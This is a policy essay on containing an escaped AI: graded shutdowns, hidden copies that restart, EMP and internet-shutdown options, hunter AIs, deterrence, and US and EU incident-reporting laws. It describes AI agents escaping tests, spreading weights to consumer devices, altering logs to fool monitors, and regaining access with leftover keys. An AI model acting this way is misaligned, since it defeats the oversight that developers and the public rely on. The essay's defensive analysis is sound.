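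How hard an AI is to contain depends on how capable it is and how far it has spread. A very capable AI that has only just escaped still relies on computers that people can identify, so there is a short time to stop it. A swarm of much weaker agents copying themselves across home computers may be harder to get rid of. Class 1 measures could miss it completely, because they are designed for an AI that depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher also expects few incidents to involve just two or three data centres. Once an AI has outgrown one data centre, it has probably spread to many, so officials may have to go straight from a small, local measure to a very disruptive one.

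### Copies that wait

A contained AI may still be running, or may restart when power returns. If the authorities lift the restrictions before removing the AI, they will face the same threat again.

Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical case in which an AI spreads its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, over many consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that restrictions are easing. The AI would run slowly, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed. Getting into so many devices would take long planning and great skill in hacking or persuasion.

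A much simpler version of this happened in July 2026, when a second group of OpenAI's agents used leftover keys to regain administrator access. This did not require any agent to plan for its survival, but it supports Gruetzemacher's point that stopping an agent and removing what it has left behind are separate jobs.

After an accident, removal may only require disabling whatever let the agents coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the systems in a safe mode, with limited functions, until staff have checked them. A hostile AI is harder to remove because it may deceive or persuade the people looking for it. Specialised AI might help to find and remove it, but nobody has shown that this would work.

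The surest way to regain control is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. A hidden AI would probably avoid drawing attention, and the case for reconnecting would grow stronger with each week that passed without incident.

### Reserves for a shutdown

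The longer removal takes, the more harm the containment does. Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without digital networks could badly disrupt supply chains, and a long power cut would be worse. He would also judge a recovery by its lasting effects as well as its speed. For example, a government that restored the networks by giving one company permanent control of them might have fewer options in the next crisis.

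Reserves of food, medicine and power reduce this harm, and they may also make leaders more willing to act. A minister who knows that hospitals have three weeks of generator fuel, rather than two days, can decide sooner to cut the power. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Medicines need similar planning, as does gas in countries with cold winters.

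Reserves are of little use if people have no way to contain the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore also wants controls that software can't override. Robots would have hardware that stopped them working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Large power plants would keep a physical shutdown that nobody could bypass over a network, and restarting them would take two people on site. He wants experts to list every such condition that containment depends on. Nobody could ever be sure the list was complete, and he is unsure which organisation could manage the work.

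Gruetzemacher also thinks these preparations might deter a hostile AI by making a takeover harder to plan. That assumes the AI weighs its chances and has time to wait. He notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take a large risk anyway.

### Triggers, drills and limits set in advance

Gruetzemacher leaves out how anyone would detect and confirm an incident. Somani and colleagues, who cover more of this in their 2025 report for RAND, found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers do most of the testing themselves, outsiders check little of it, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A freely available model may go unmonitored once someone has modified it.

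Their recommendations cover three areas:

- For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition and a set of criteria. Developers and researchers should make their tests more reliable, and governments should share information and track large computing resources.
- For escalation, developers should decide in advance who gets told what, and rehearse it regularly. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns. Developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes should also coordinate better across sectors and borders.
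- For containment and mitigation, developers should prepare measures that are fast and flexible, and support research into better ones. Governments should help to protect model weights from theft.

At least one paper has since proposed the missing threshold. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, grades warning signs on a scale up to Level 5. Isolated incidents in real use are Level 2, and a consistent pattern across several deployments is Level 3. Level 4 signs include deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. A firm could attach a decision to each level, such as requiring a call to its competitors at Level 3.

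Earlier work on emergency planning had already proposed triggers for emergency action. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government hold drills, regularly interview AI developers' staff and run a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. If officials saw signs that an AI was improving itself out of control, they would have 48 hours to halt its development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. A hotline might have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to discover that they were investigating the same attack.

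China has put some of this planning into official guidance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to handling emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025.

A firm can also limit the damage from an incident before one happens. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) recommends looking at where an AI works, what it can affect and what it has permission to do, which does not require predicting the AI's abilities. For a warehouse agent, a firm would first ask what else would fail if the agent did. It would then ask whether the agent needs to contact suppliers and, if so, how much it may spend without a person's approval. Stix and colleagues warn that a more advanced AI might persuade poorly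 informed users to give it more access, so whoever grants access should probably not be someone who works with the agent every day.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken these limits until some AI has enough access and ability that a single fault could cause a disaster. They think a loss of control would then be very hard to avoid forever, because even a well-aligned system can malfunction. Whether that is true depends on how the risk changes over time. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is about 40%. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out, along with testing and monitoring to keep the yearly risk down.

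### Agents in the warehouses

Suppose four logistics firms each run ten warehouses that supply supermarkets and pharmacies. All four firms use AI agents to order stock and direct robots. The costs in this example are assumptions.

At two in the morning, an agent at one firm starts ordering the same part thousands of times. Jackson describes a similar mistake and recommends a limit on orders per hour. The firm has such a limit, which stops the orders. So far the incident looks like an accident, and the night manager could simply reset the limit.

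Before she does, an engineer finds unfamiliar programs running under the agent's account and altered entries in its log. The firm calls the other three, and by mid-morning they have found the same programs. The pattern is now at Level 3 on the institute's scale, and the altered log may indicate Level 4. The chief executives have to assume the agents are hostile.

All four firms decide to disconnect. Site managers cut their warehouses' outside links and stop the robots with switches that bypass the software, and staff pick goods from printed lists. The firms also ask their cloud provider to suspend the accounts the agents use. Jackson notes that data centre operators find it hard to identify one customer's misbehaving AI among all the others, and wants them to develop the ability to do so. Without it, the provider might have to disconnect hospitals and banks as well. The firms are somewhere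 between Class 0 and Class 1 on Gruetzemacher's scale.

Engineers remove the agents by rebuilding the servers from backups made before the first break-in and replacing every password and key. They also check the robots and handheld scanners, where a copy of an agent might remain. One warehouse then restarts in a safe mode in which its agents can read data but not give orders. The four firms reconnect only when all of them are ready, because one that reconnects too early could let the agents back in everywhere.

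Pharmacy deliveries come first during recovery. Staff also have to remove what Jackson calls "information debris", in this case false orders and wrong stock figures.

| Step | Who decides | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the order limit trips | Nobody; the night manager can reset it | $5,000 for an hour's lost orders |
| Decision: the firms search their systems and consider disconnecting | Each chief executive, for that firm's warehouses | $20,000 for the search |
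| Containment: two days of work by hand | Site managers carry out the order; the cloud provider decides about the accounts | $8 million, at $100,000 per warehouse per day |
| Removal: six more days by hand | The four heads of security together | $24 million |
| Recovery: staff recount the stock | Operations directors, with health and food authorities advising on priorities | $384,000 |

The programs might turn out to be a supplier's badly documented update. If engineers confirm this within two days, the firms lose about $8 million. If they can't rule out an attack and go through every step, the firms lose about $32.4 million.

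Suppose that hostile agents, if left alone, would do $200 million of damage, and that the full response would save $167.6 million after its own costs. If a false alarm would cost $8 million, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance that the agents are hostile is above about 4.6%. If larger pharmacy stocks and practised staff halved the daily cost of working by hand, that threshold would fall to about 2.1%, so the firms could act on weaker evidence.

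A single firm may still wait, because acting would lose it $2 million over the two days while much of the benefit would go to its competitors and their customers. Jackson describes a similar worry after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies had little reason to pay for protection if their neighbours stayed exposed. The four firms could agree in advance to share the cost of a false alarm.

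### Where the plans could fail

Nobody has tried any of these plans on a loss of control on the scale Gruetzemacher has in mind. Trading halts and reactor shutdowns have long track records, but the dangers they guard against don't try to get round them. Gruetzemacher calls his distinction between circuit breakers and escalation underdeveloped, and says a usable framework needs much more work. He also says he hasn't worked out how responders would tell an accident from an attack. In the warehouse example, the first sign looked like an ordinary mistake, and resetting the limit would have let the agents continue. A firm can lower that risk by requiring someone to look for the cause before any reset.

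Detection may also come too late. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher replies that the response should still work when detection is poor, and that catastrophic incidents may be easier to spot than small ones. The second point is true but offers little reassurance, because an incident is easiest to spot after it has grown. His better answer is to rely on developers, who he thinks are probably the only ones able to stop a hostile AI while Class 0 measures are enough. He wants each developer to have its own response plan with internal circuit breakers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious agents is a step in that direction. International help also has to start early. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that thresholds must trigger a response while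 cooperation can still help with containment.

It is also unclear who could order a private company to disconnect. Jackson points out that firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre suspected of hosting a harmful agent would be much more complicated. Even with the authority, responders might not work out what to shut down in time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about authorities. Jackson wants state and local governments to settle questions about their own authority before an incident. He adds that most measures to build resilience do not require knowing who or what caused the trouble. The four logistics firms, for example, can cut their own links without waiting for an order.

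The problem is worse across borders. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country acting alone could manage a widely spread AI without violating other countries' sovereignty, and his framework doesn't resolve this. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggests using international organisations that can act under their existing mandates without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. That would help with coordination, but it wouldn't allow one country to switch off a data centre in another.

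Automatic stops can cause the harm they guard against. Jackson quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems and warned that safety devices may make things worse while nobody understands the problem. An added alarm can also create new ways for a system to fail. Gruetzemacher guards against these risks mainly with quick resets and by generally ruling out automatic breakers for the most drastic shutdowns. But he also requires that a compromised breaker leave systems disconnected, so an attacker could easily cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker.

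In the warehouses, the order limit could trip during a flu outbreak, when pharmacies really need thousands of packs of the same medicine. Delaying a medicine by an hour may do harm, even though the same delay matters little for a spare part. For medicines, the firms could set the limit to slow the orders down and trigger a call to a pharmacist, who can approve them by phone.

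## Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

The four logistics firms could rebuild their servers because they knew which ones the agents had used. If an AI had copied itself to computers all over the world, nobody would know which ones to rebuild. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that might still reach it and found none of them reliable: nuclear explosions at high altitude, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI built to fight the rogue AI.

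### What the study assumes

In Vermeer's scenario, a rogue AI has spread worldwide or soon will. The authorities have concluded that it will probably cause a catastrophe very soon, threatening both the population and the survival of the US government. The AI can act in the physical world and keep running without human maintenance. The United States has to respond quickly and may have to do so alone.

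Under these assumptions, Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which belong to the graded responses that Gruetzemacher describes. He also leaves out missile strikes on power stations and high-powered microwave weapons, because they would be hard to use worldwide. He sets aside attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks they are probably essential to an overall strategy.

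Two of the assumptions make drastic action look more attractive than it might be in practice. If the AI still needed technicians and spare parts, people could stop supplying it, which would be slower but much less destructive. Officials would also rarely be as sure of the threat as Vermeer supposes. In RAND's exercise, the players did not know during the first week of the crisis that an AI was behind it.

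### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

Detonating a nuclear warhead high above the Earth would be an attempt to wreck the electronics that the AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first, very fast part of the pulse creates a high voltage in anything that conducts electricity. When it peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy the small components connected to it. Longer cables pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage power lines and the equipment attached to them.

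The United States set off an electromagnetic pulse in 1962 when it exploded a 1.45-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. Higher explosions produce weaker pulses on the ground, and Vermeer expects peak strength only from explosions below about 100 km. An explosion at that height could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland.

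Vermeer estimates that coverage at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions for the contiguous United States, about 150 for a tenth of the world's land, and about 1,500 for all of it. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Even a full-strength electromagnetic pulse might not disable the data centres. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so an antenna inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could find out the real effect without setting off a pulse.

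He lists four conditions for the plan to make sense. The pulse has to do enough damage, the United States needs enough suitable warheads and rockets, the pulse has to harm the AI more than it harms people, and other nuclear powers must not strike back. If the AI recovered from backups or acted through shielded robots, people would have destroyed the power, telephones and computers they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers would see a launch that looked like a first strike. The United States could try to explain the launch to them beforehand, but that would take time, and the measure appeals because one country can use it quickly.

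If each of the four conditions had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, which is fairly generous, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. Vermeer gives no such figures, but he doubts that all the conditions could be met and concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. For a known target, such as a single cluster of data centres, he expects that cutting the power would be better anyway.

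### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown has the narrower aim of stopping the AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its existing copies. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach. One approach is for all the largest backbone providers to withdraw that information at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. A second targets the domain name system, the directory that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. A third is to disconnect the physical links. Vermeer thinks a government could conceivably try all three together.

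| Target | What the United States would have to do | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Take control of nearly all the largest backbone providers at once, most of them probably abroad | Private networks and routes through smaller providers |
| Domain names | Shut down 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies worldwide; nine of the 12 organisations that run them have US headquarters | Connections by number; stored copies of the directory would also keep most names working for about a day |
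| Physical links | Disconnect the 10 to 20 largest of more than 1,500 exchange points, and key groups of undersea cables | Satellites, links within countries and companies' private cables |

Domain names are probably the easiest target for the United States, but an AI is unlikely to need them, because they exist to save people from remembering numerical addresses, which software can use directly. Disabling them could therefore harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Interfering with routing would be harder to arrange, and monitoring systems might detect the change and automatically reverse it. Disconnecting the physical links is the most robust method, but disconnecting them all would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide, and Vermeer considers this impossible in the time available.

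Sceptics cite the internet's decentralised design as a reason not to fear an AI takeover of it. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that "there is no central switch to flip" and that the network was built to survive the loss of any part. That makes the internet harder for an AI to seize, but also harder for a government to turn off.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte. Sending a copy takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days if the only link left is a satellite connection of 10 megabits per second. The shutdown would hinder coordination between copies much less, because a short instruction to an existing copy would arrive in under a second.

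Shutting down the internet would cause severe harm, because payments, public safety, traffic control, the armed forces and many industrial plants all depend on it to some extent. It also wouldn't remove any copies of the AI. People would still have to find them, and organise the search without the internet.

### AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI with little or no freedom to pursue anything beyond its task. His RAND colleague Edward Geist suggested one version, "digital vermin". These programs would spread from computer to computer, adapt to each new one and use up its processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would track the rogue AI to the machines it had infected and delete it.

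Both would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could, because the rogue AI would presumably have the same ability, although it might also have secured the machines it controlled. The vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's counterattacks. They would also slow down every machine they infected, including hospital computers.

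A more basic problem with the hunter is that the restrictions keeping it under human control may make it too weak to win, but without them it could become a second rogue AI. An off switch creates a similar problem because the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional for the vermin and gives recovery after the crisis a lower priority. That choice is very risky, since it would leave people with a self-spreading, self-modifying program that nobody can stop. Vox compares the plan with the cane toads that Australia imported in the 1930s to eat beetles, which did little about the beetles and killed many other animals.

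However, the hunter might have more computing power. A rogue AI has to steal capacity from scattered machines, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that advanced chips are scarce and AI agents would need human help to get many more of them. If that were still true in a crisis, it would favour the defenders. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but are also highly speculative.

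Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because later measures can disable earlier ones. AI tools can't chase copies of the rogue AI across a network that has been switched off, and a pulse might destroy the data centres the tools run in. He accepts that even all three measures together might not be enough.

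### Acting before the AI has spread

People have much better options while they can still identify where the AI is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from building a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. A state might corrupt a rival's training data or model weights, or interfere with the cooling or power of its data centres. Missile strikes would be the last resort. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities.

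Such sabotage is possible because training the most advanced models takes large sites that are hard to hide. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a finished model takes far less computing power, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Once a copy exists elsewhere, bombing the original data centre destroys only one copy, and may also destroy records that would help people find the others.

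The copy needs somewhere to run. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes an AI that finds a way to run on a cloud company's computers, either by paying for the service itself or by using a service whose paying customers don't know it is there. There could be very little time to prevent this. In the earlier example, sending a copy took 13 minutes, less than half the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to check an alarm.

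Colgan and colleagues also looked at cutting the electricity to an AI running on known hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm's agent runs on rented servers and has broken into a few hundred organisations. Cutting the power may fail even in this case because data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and order a shutdown.

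Sabotage between states has further problems:

- Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, isn't confident that it would delay a project even by months, since developers keep backups. He thinks that missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war.
- States have to know how far a rival has got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's supporters admit.
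- *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a project's security would have to be good enough to keep the AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it.
- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects better algorithms and distributed training to make big data centres unnecessary eventually, so there would be no obvious target even before an AI escaped.

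Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that threats of sabotage are likely in any case, because no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. The likelihood of such threats is a good reason to agree on limits beforehand, but it doesn't make sabotage more effective.

A stop mechanism inside the chips could work without anyone having to find the AI. In 2024, the think tank CNAS proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation, which someone could withhold in an emergency. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they need to be much harder to circumvent. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip, and chips sold without it would keep working. This would take years, but the mechanism would do far less damage than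 a nuclear pulse. The proposal supports Vermeer's conclusion that planning with other countries before a crisis could open up better options.

### The case for studying bad options

Some critics think planning for AI catastrophes encourages people to believe in them. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that the AI companies' exercises repeat a thirty-year pattern in cybersecurity policy, in which officials treat disaster as inevitable and news media treat the scenario itself as evidence. His warning also applies to Vermeer's study, which assumed a worldwide rogue AI in order to examine responses to it and so provides no evidence that one is likely.

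Planning could also be dangerous. A rival government might see a plan for nuclear explosions in space as preparation for an attack, and a president who has a plan may be more willing to use it.

The strongest reason to research these measures is that leaders would probably consider them anyway. Vermeer told Vox that people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work or cause as many problems as they solve. A real committee in the position that Smith and colleagues gave their players would have to recommend a response to the president, even if no one had studied the options. An official who knows that an electromagnetic pulse might take 150 warheads, miss the data centres and start a nuclear war is less likely to suggest one.

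This argument justifies studying the measures on paper, but it is much weaker as a reason to build them. A hunter AI that could spread by itself might escape during a test and become a rogue AI itself.

Studies like Vermeer's are also useful to organisations that would suffer the side effects of these measures. A water company has no say in whether a government shuts down the internet, but if it can run its plant in isolation, it has done most of the preparation. An electromagnetic pulse would be harder to survive, although hand-operated valves have no electronics to damage. Spare controllers would probably have a better chance if kept unplugged in a closed metal cabinet, away from long cables.

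## What laws and company policies require

Nearly all the preparations described so far are voluntary. As of December 2026, a few laws impose duties related to the risk of losing control of an AI, but only on the companies that train the largest models. A water company or a parcel firm has no duties under these laws, even if someone else's AI shuts down its operations.

Three US states have passed AI safety laws. California's was the first and has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the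 governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, on 6 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that a company that doesn't sign the EU's voluntary code of practice has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

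### Four sets of rules

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
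| How the rules word the risk | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | The same | The same | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| What to assess beforehand | Dangerous capabilities, and the risks of using the model inside the company | The same, described "in detail" | The same from 2028, with a yearly independent audit | Risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that no current model has reached |
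| How fast to report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same danger | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 of the AI Act) |

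The limit of 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, applies to the calculations used in training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. A developer over that limit but under $500 million in revenue must still report incidents in all three states, though only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", the event that a developer has to report. It covers four cases:

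- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined in the table or through weapons or unsupervised crime, comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

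None of the three laws defines "loss of control". More importantly, losing control is not enough by itself, because someone must also be hurt. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. Only the fourth case might cover it, because the agents altered records of what they had done, though apparently to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. A lawyer could argue either side, so the best-documented escape so far may not have been reportable under SB 53. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit much better.

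The duty to assess risks beforehand suits such cases better. Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it gets around their oversight. In California they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Rules on internal use matter because the agents of 2026 got out during tests, when a law that applied only at release would not yet have covered them.

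The state laws don't set a required level of safety. Each large developer writes and publishes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following it. That gives companies a reason to promise little. New York tries to limit this by requiring a detailed account of how the developer "handles" each risk, while California requires the developer to say how it "approaches" them. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result.

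The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under the AI Act, it could be fined at most $600 million.

### An agent stops a hospital supplier

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing a new version of a model that it already sells in the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent leaves the test system and breaks into a company that delivers dialysis fluid to hospitals from warehouses in New York, Illinois and Ireland. The supplier's ordering system stops working that afternoon.

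At nine on Tuesday morning, the developer realises that its agent is responsible and finds that the agent altered a log its monitors rely on. Nobody has been hurt yet. At three on Wednesday afternoon, a hospital reports that a patient has become seriously ill after missing a treatment.

| What the developer learns | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m.: its agent stopped the orders | EU: report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, if this is one | Thursday 4 March |
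| The same | EU: report a serious cybersecurity breach | Sunday 7 March |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m.: the agent altered the log | New York and Illinois: report, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. |
| The same | California: report, on the same condition | Wednesday 17 March |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m.: a patient is ill | All three states: tell a suitable authority, if more patients are in imminent danger | Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. |
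| The same | New York and Illinois: report a loss of control causing injury | Saturday 6 March, 3 p.m. |
| The same | California: report a loss of control causing injury | Thursday 18 March |

All these duties fall on the developer. The EU deadlines are the least certain to apply, because the version that escaped was not yet on the market and a stoppage of a few days may not count as irreversible. New York's law applies even though the developer is in California, because the model was running partly on computers in a New York warehouse.

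The table also shows a gap in the state laws. The 24-hour duty applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger. On Tuesday the developer may know that hospitals are about to run out of dialysis fluid, but unless the altered log counts as a critical safety incident, the laws, read literally, don't require an urgent warning until a patient is hurt. A responsible developer would call the authorities on Tuesday anyway, but a small change to the definition of a critical safety incident would remove any doubt about whether it has to.

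The developer may also deny that it caused the injury. It could argue that the hospital should have kept more fluid in stock, or that the supplier's security was poor. New York's law expressly leaves a large developer free to blame someone else for the harm.

### What falls on the supplier

The supplier has to deal with most of the consequences. It has to work out which hospitals will run out of fluid first, find another source and run its warehouses by hand. Its contracts with the hospitals still apply, as do any data-protection and health rules that covered it before.

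None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the supplier what happened. The developer reports to a state office, which may pass the report to other public bodies. The laws exempt the report from freedom-of-information requests. The offices will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The supplier could therefore spend days looking for a human criminal while the developer and a state office know the cause. Hugging Face was in a similar position for several days in July 2026, although OpenAI didn't know the cause either.

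The supplier can report the incident itself, since all three states must give the public a way to do so. State offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for a late report, so the supplier can't sue over one. It may still be able to sue for its losses under ordinary liability law, which the three acts leave in place. It would need evidence for that, so it should copy its own logs before rebuilding the servers.

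Contracts can fill part of the gap. A firm that buys an AI agent can require the seller to report any misbehaviour within 24 hours. This doesn't help when the agent comes from a company the firm has never dealt with, as in the example. The hospitals can do more about that risk by asking suppliers how long they could deliver without their computers and keeping enough stock to cover the rest of an outage.

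### A federal law could change the deadlines

Congress may replace some of these state rules. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers developers above the same 10²⁶ limit. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

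On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. A state law with a short deadline and no audits is hard to rank against a federal law with a longer deadline and strict audits.

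Industry wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This objection is weaker for these three laws than for most, because they exempt developers below the computing limit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

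Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A developer planning for 2027 should probably prepare for the 72-hour deadline. The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to regulate organisations that use AI, so a later state law could impose duties on firms such as the hospital supplier.

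### What a government could order in an emergency

Reporting deadlines help a government only if it can act on the reports. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and calls for mass monitoring and prevention. Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The September 2025 guide for generative AI services uses the same phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

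This gives officials a common procedure, but Zhang and colleagues consider the preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. Most Chinese AI rules address harmful content and ordinary security. The authorities can act quickly, though. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. Restricting software in state-run workplaces is much easier than stopping an agent outside anyone's control.

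The United States has less of a plan. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) found that knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that voluntary information sharing with the government was already running into difficulties. It recommended preparing compulsory rules on information sharing and testing, in case the voluntary system fails. It also recommended that AI companies help update the government's cyber-incident playbooks, which would give officials some of the expertise that RAND's players lacked.

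Chatham House recommends that governments create emergency powers in advance, to take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to court review. None of the three US state laws creates such powers or lets officials order a dangerous model switched off, though New York and Illinois can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current registration.

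The laws also do not require developers to build an off switch. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the legislature passed it in 2024. Chatham House still wants developers to build kill switches that can shut down or pause a system.

The main objection to shutdown rules is that a developer can switch off only the copies it controls, not those that people have downloaded. SB 1047's shutdown rule applied only to models under the developer's control. Cloud companies could suspend the accounts of people who run a dangerous copy on rented machines, which would help in many cases but not with privately owned computers.

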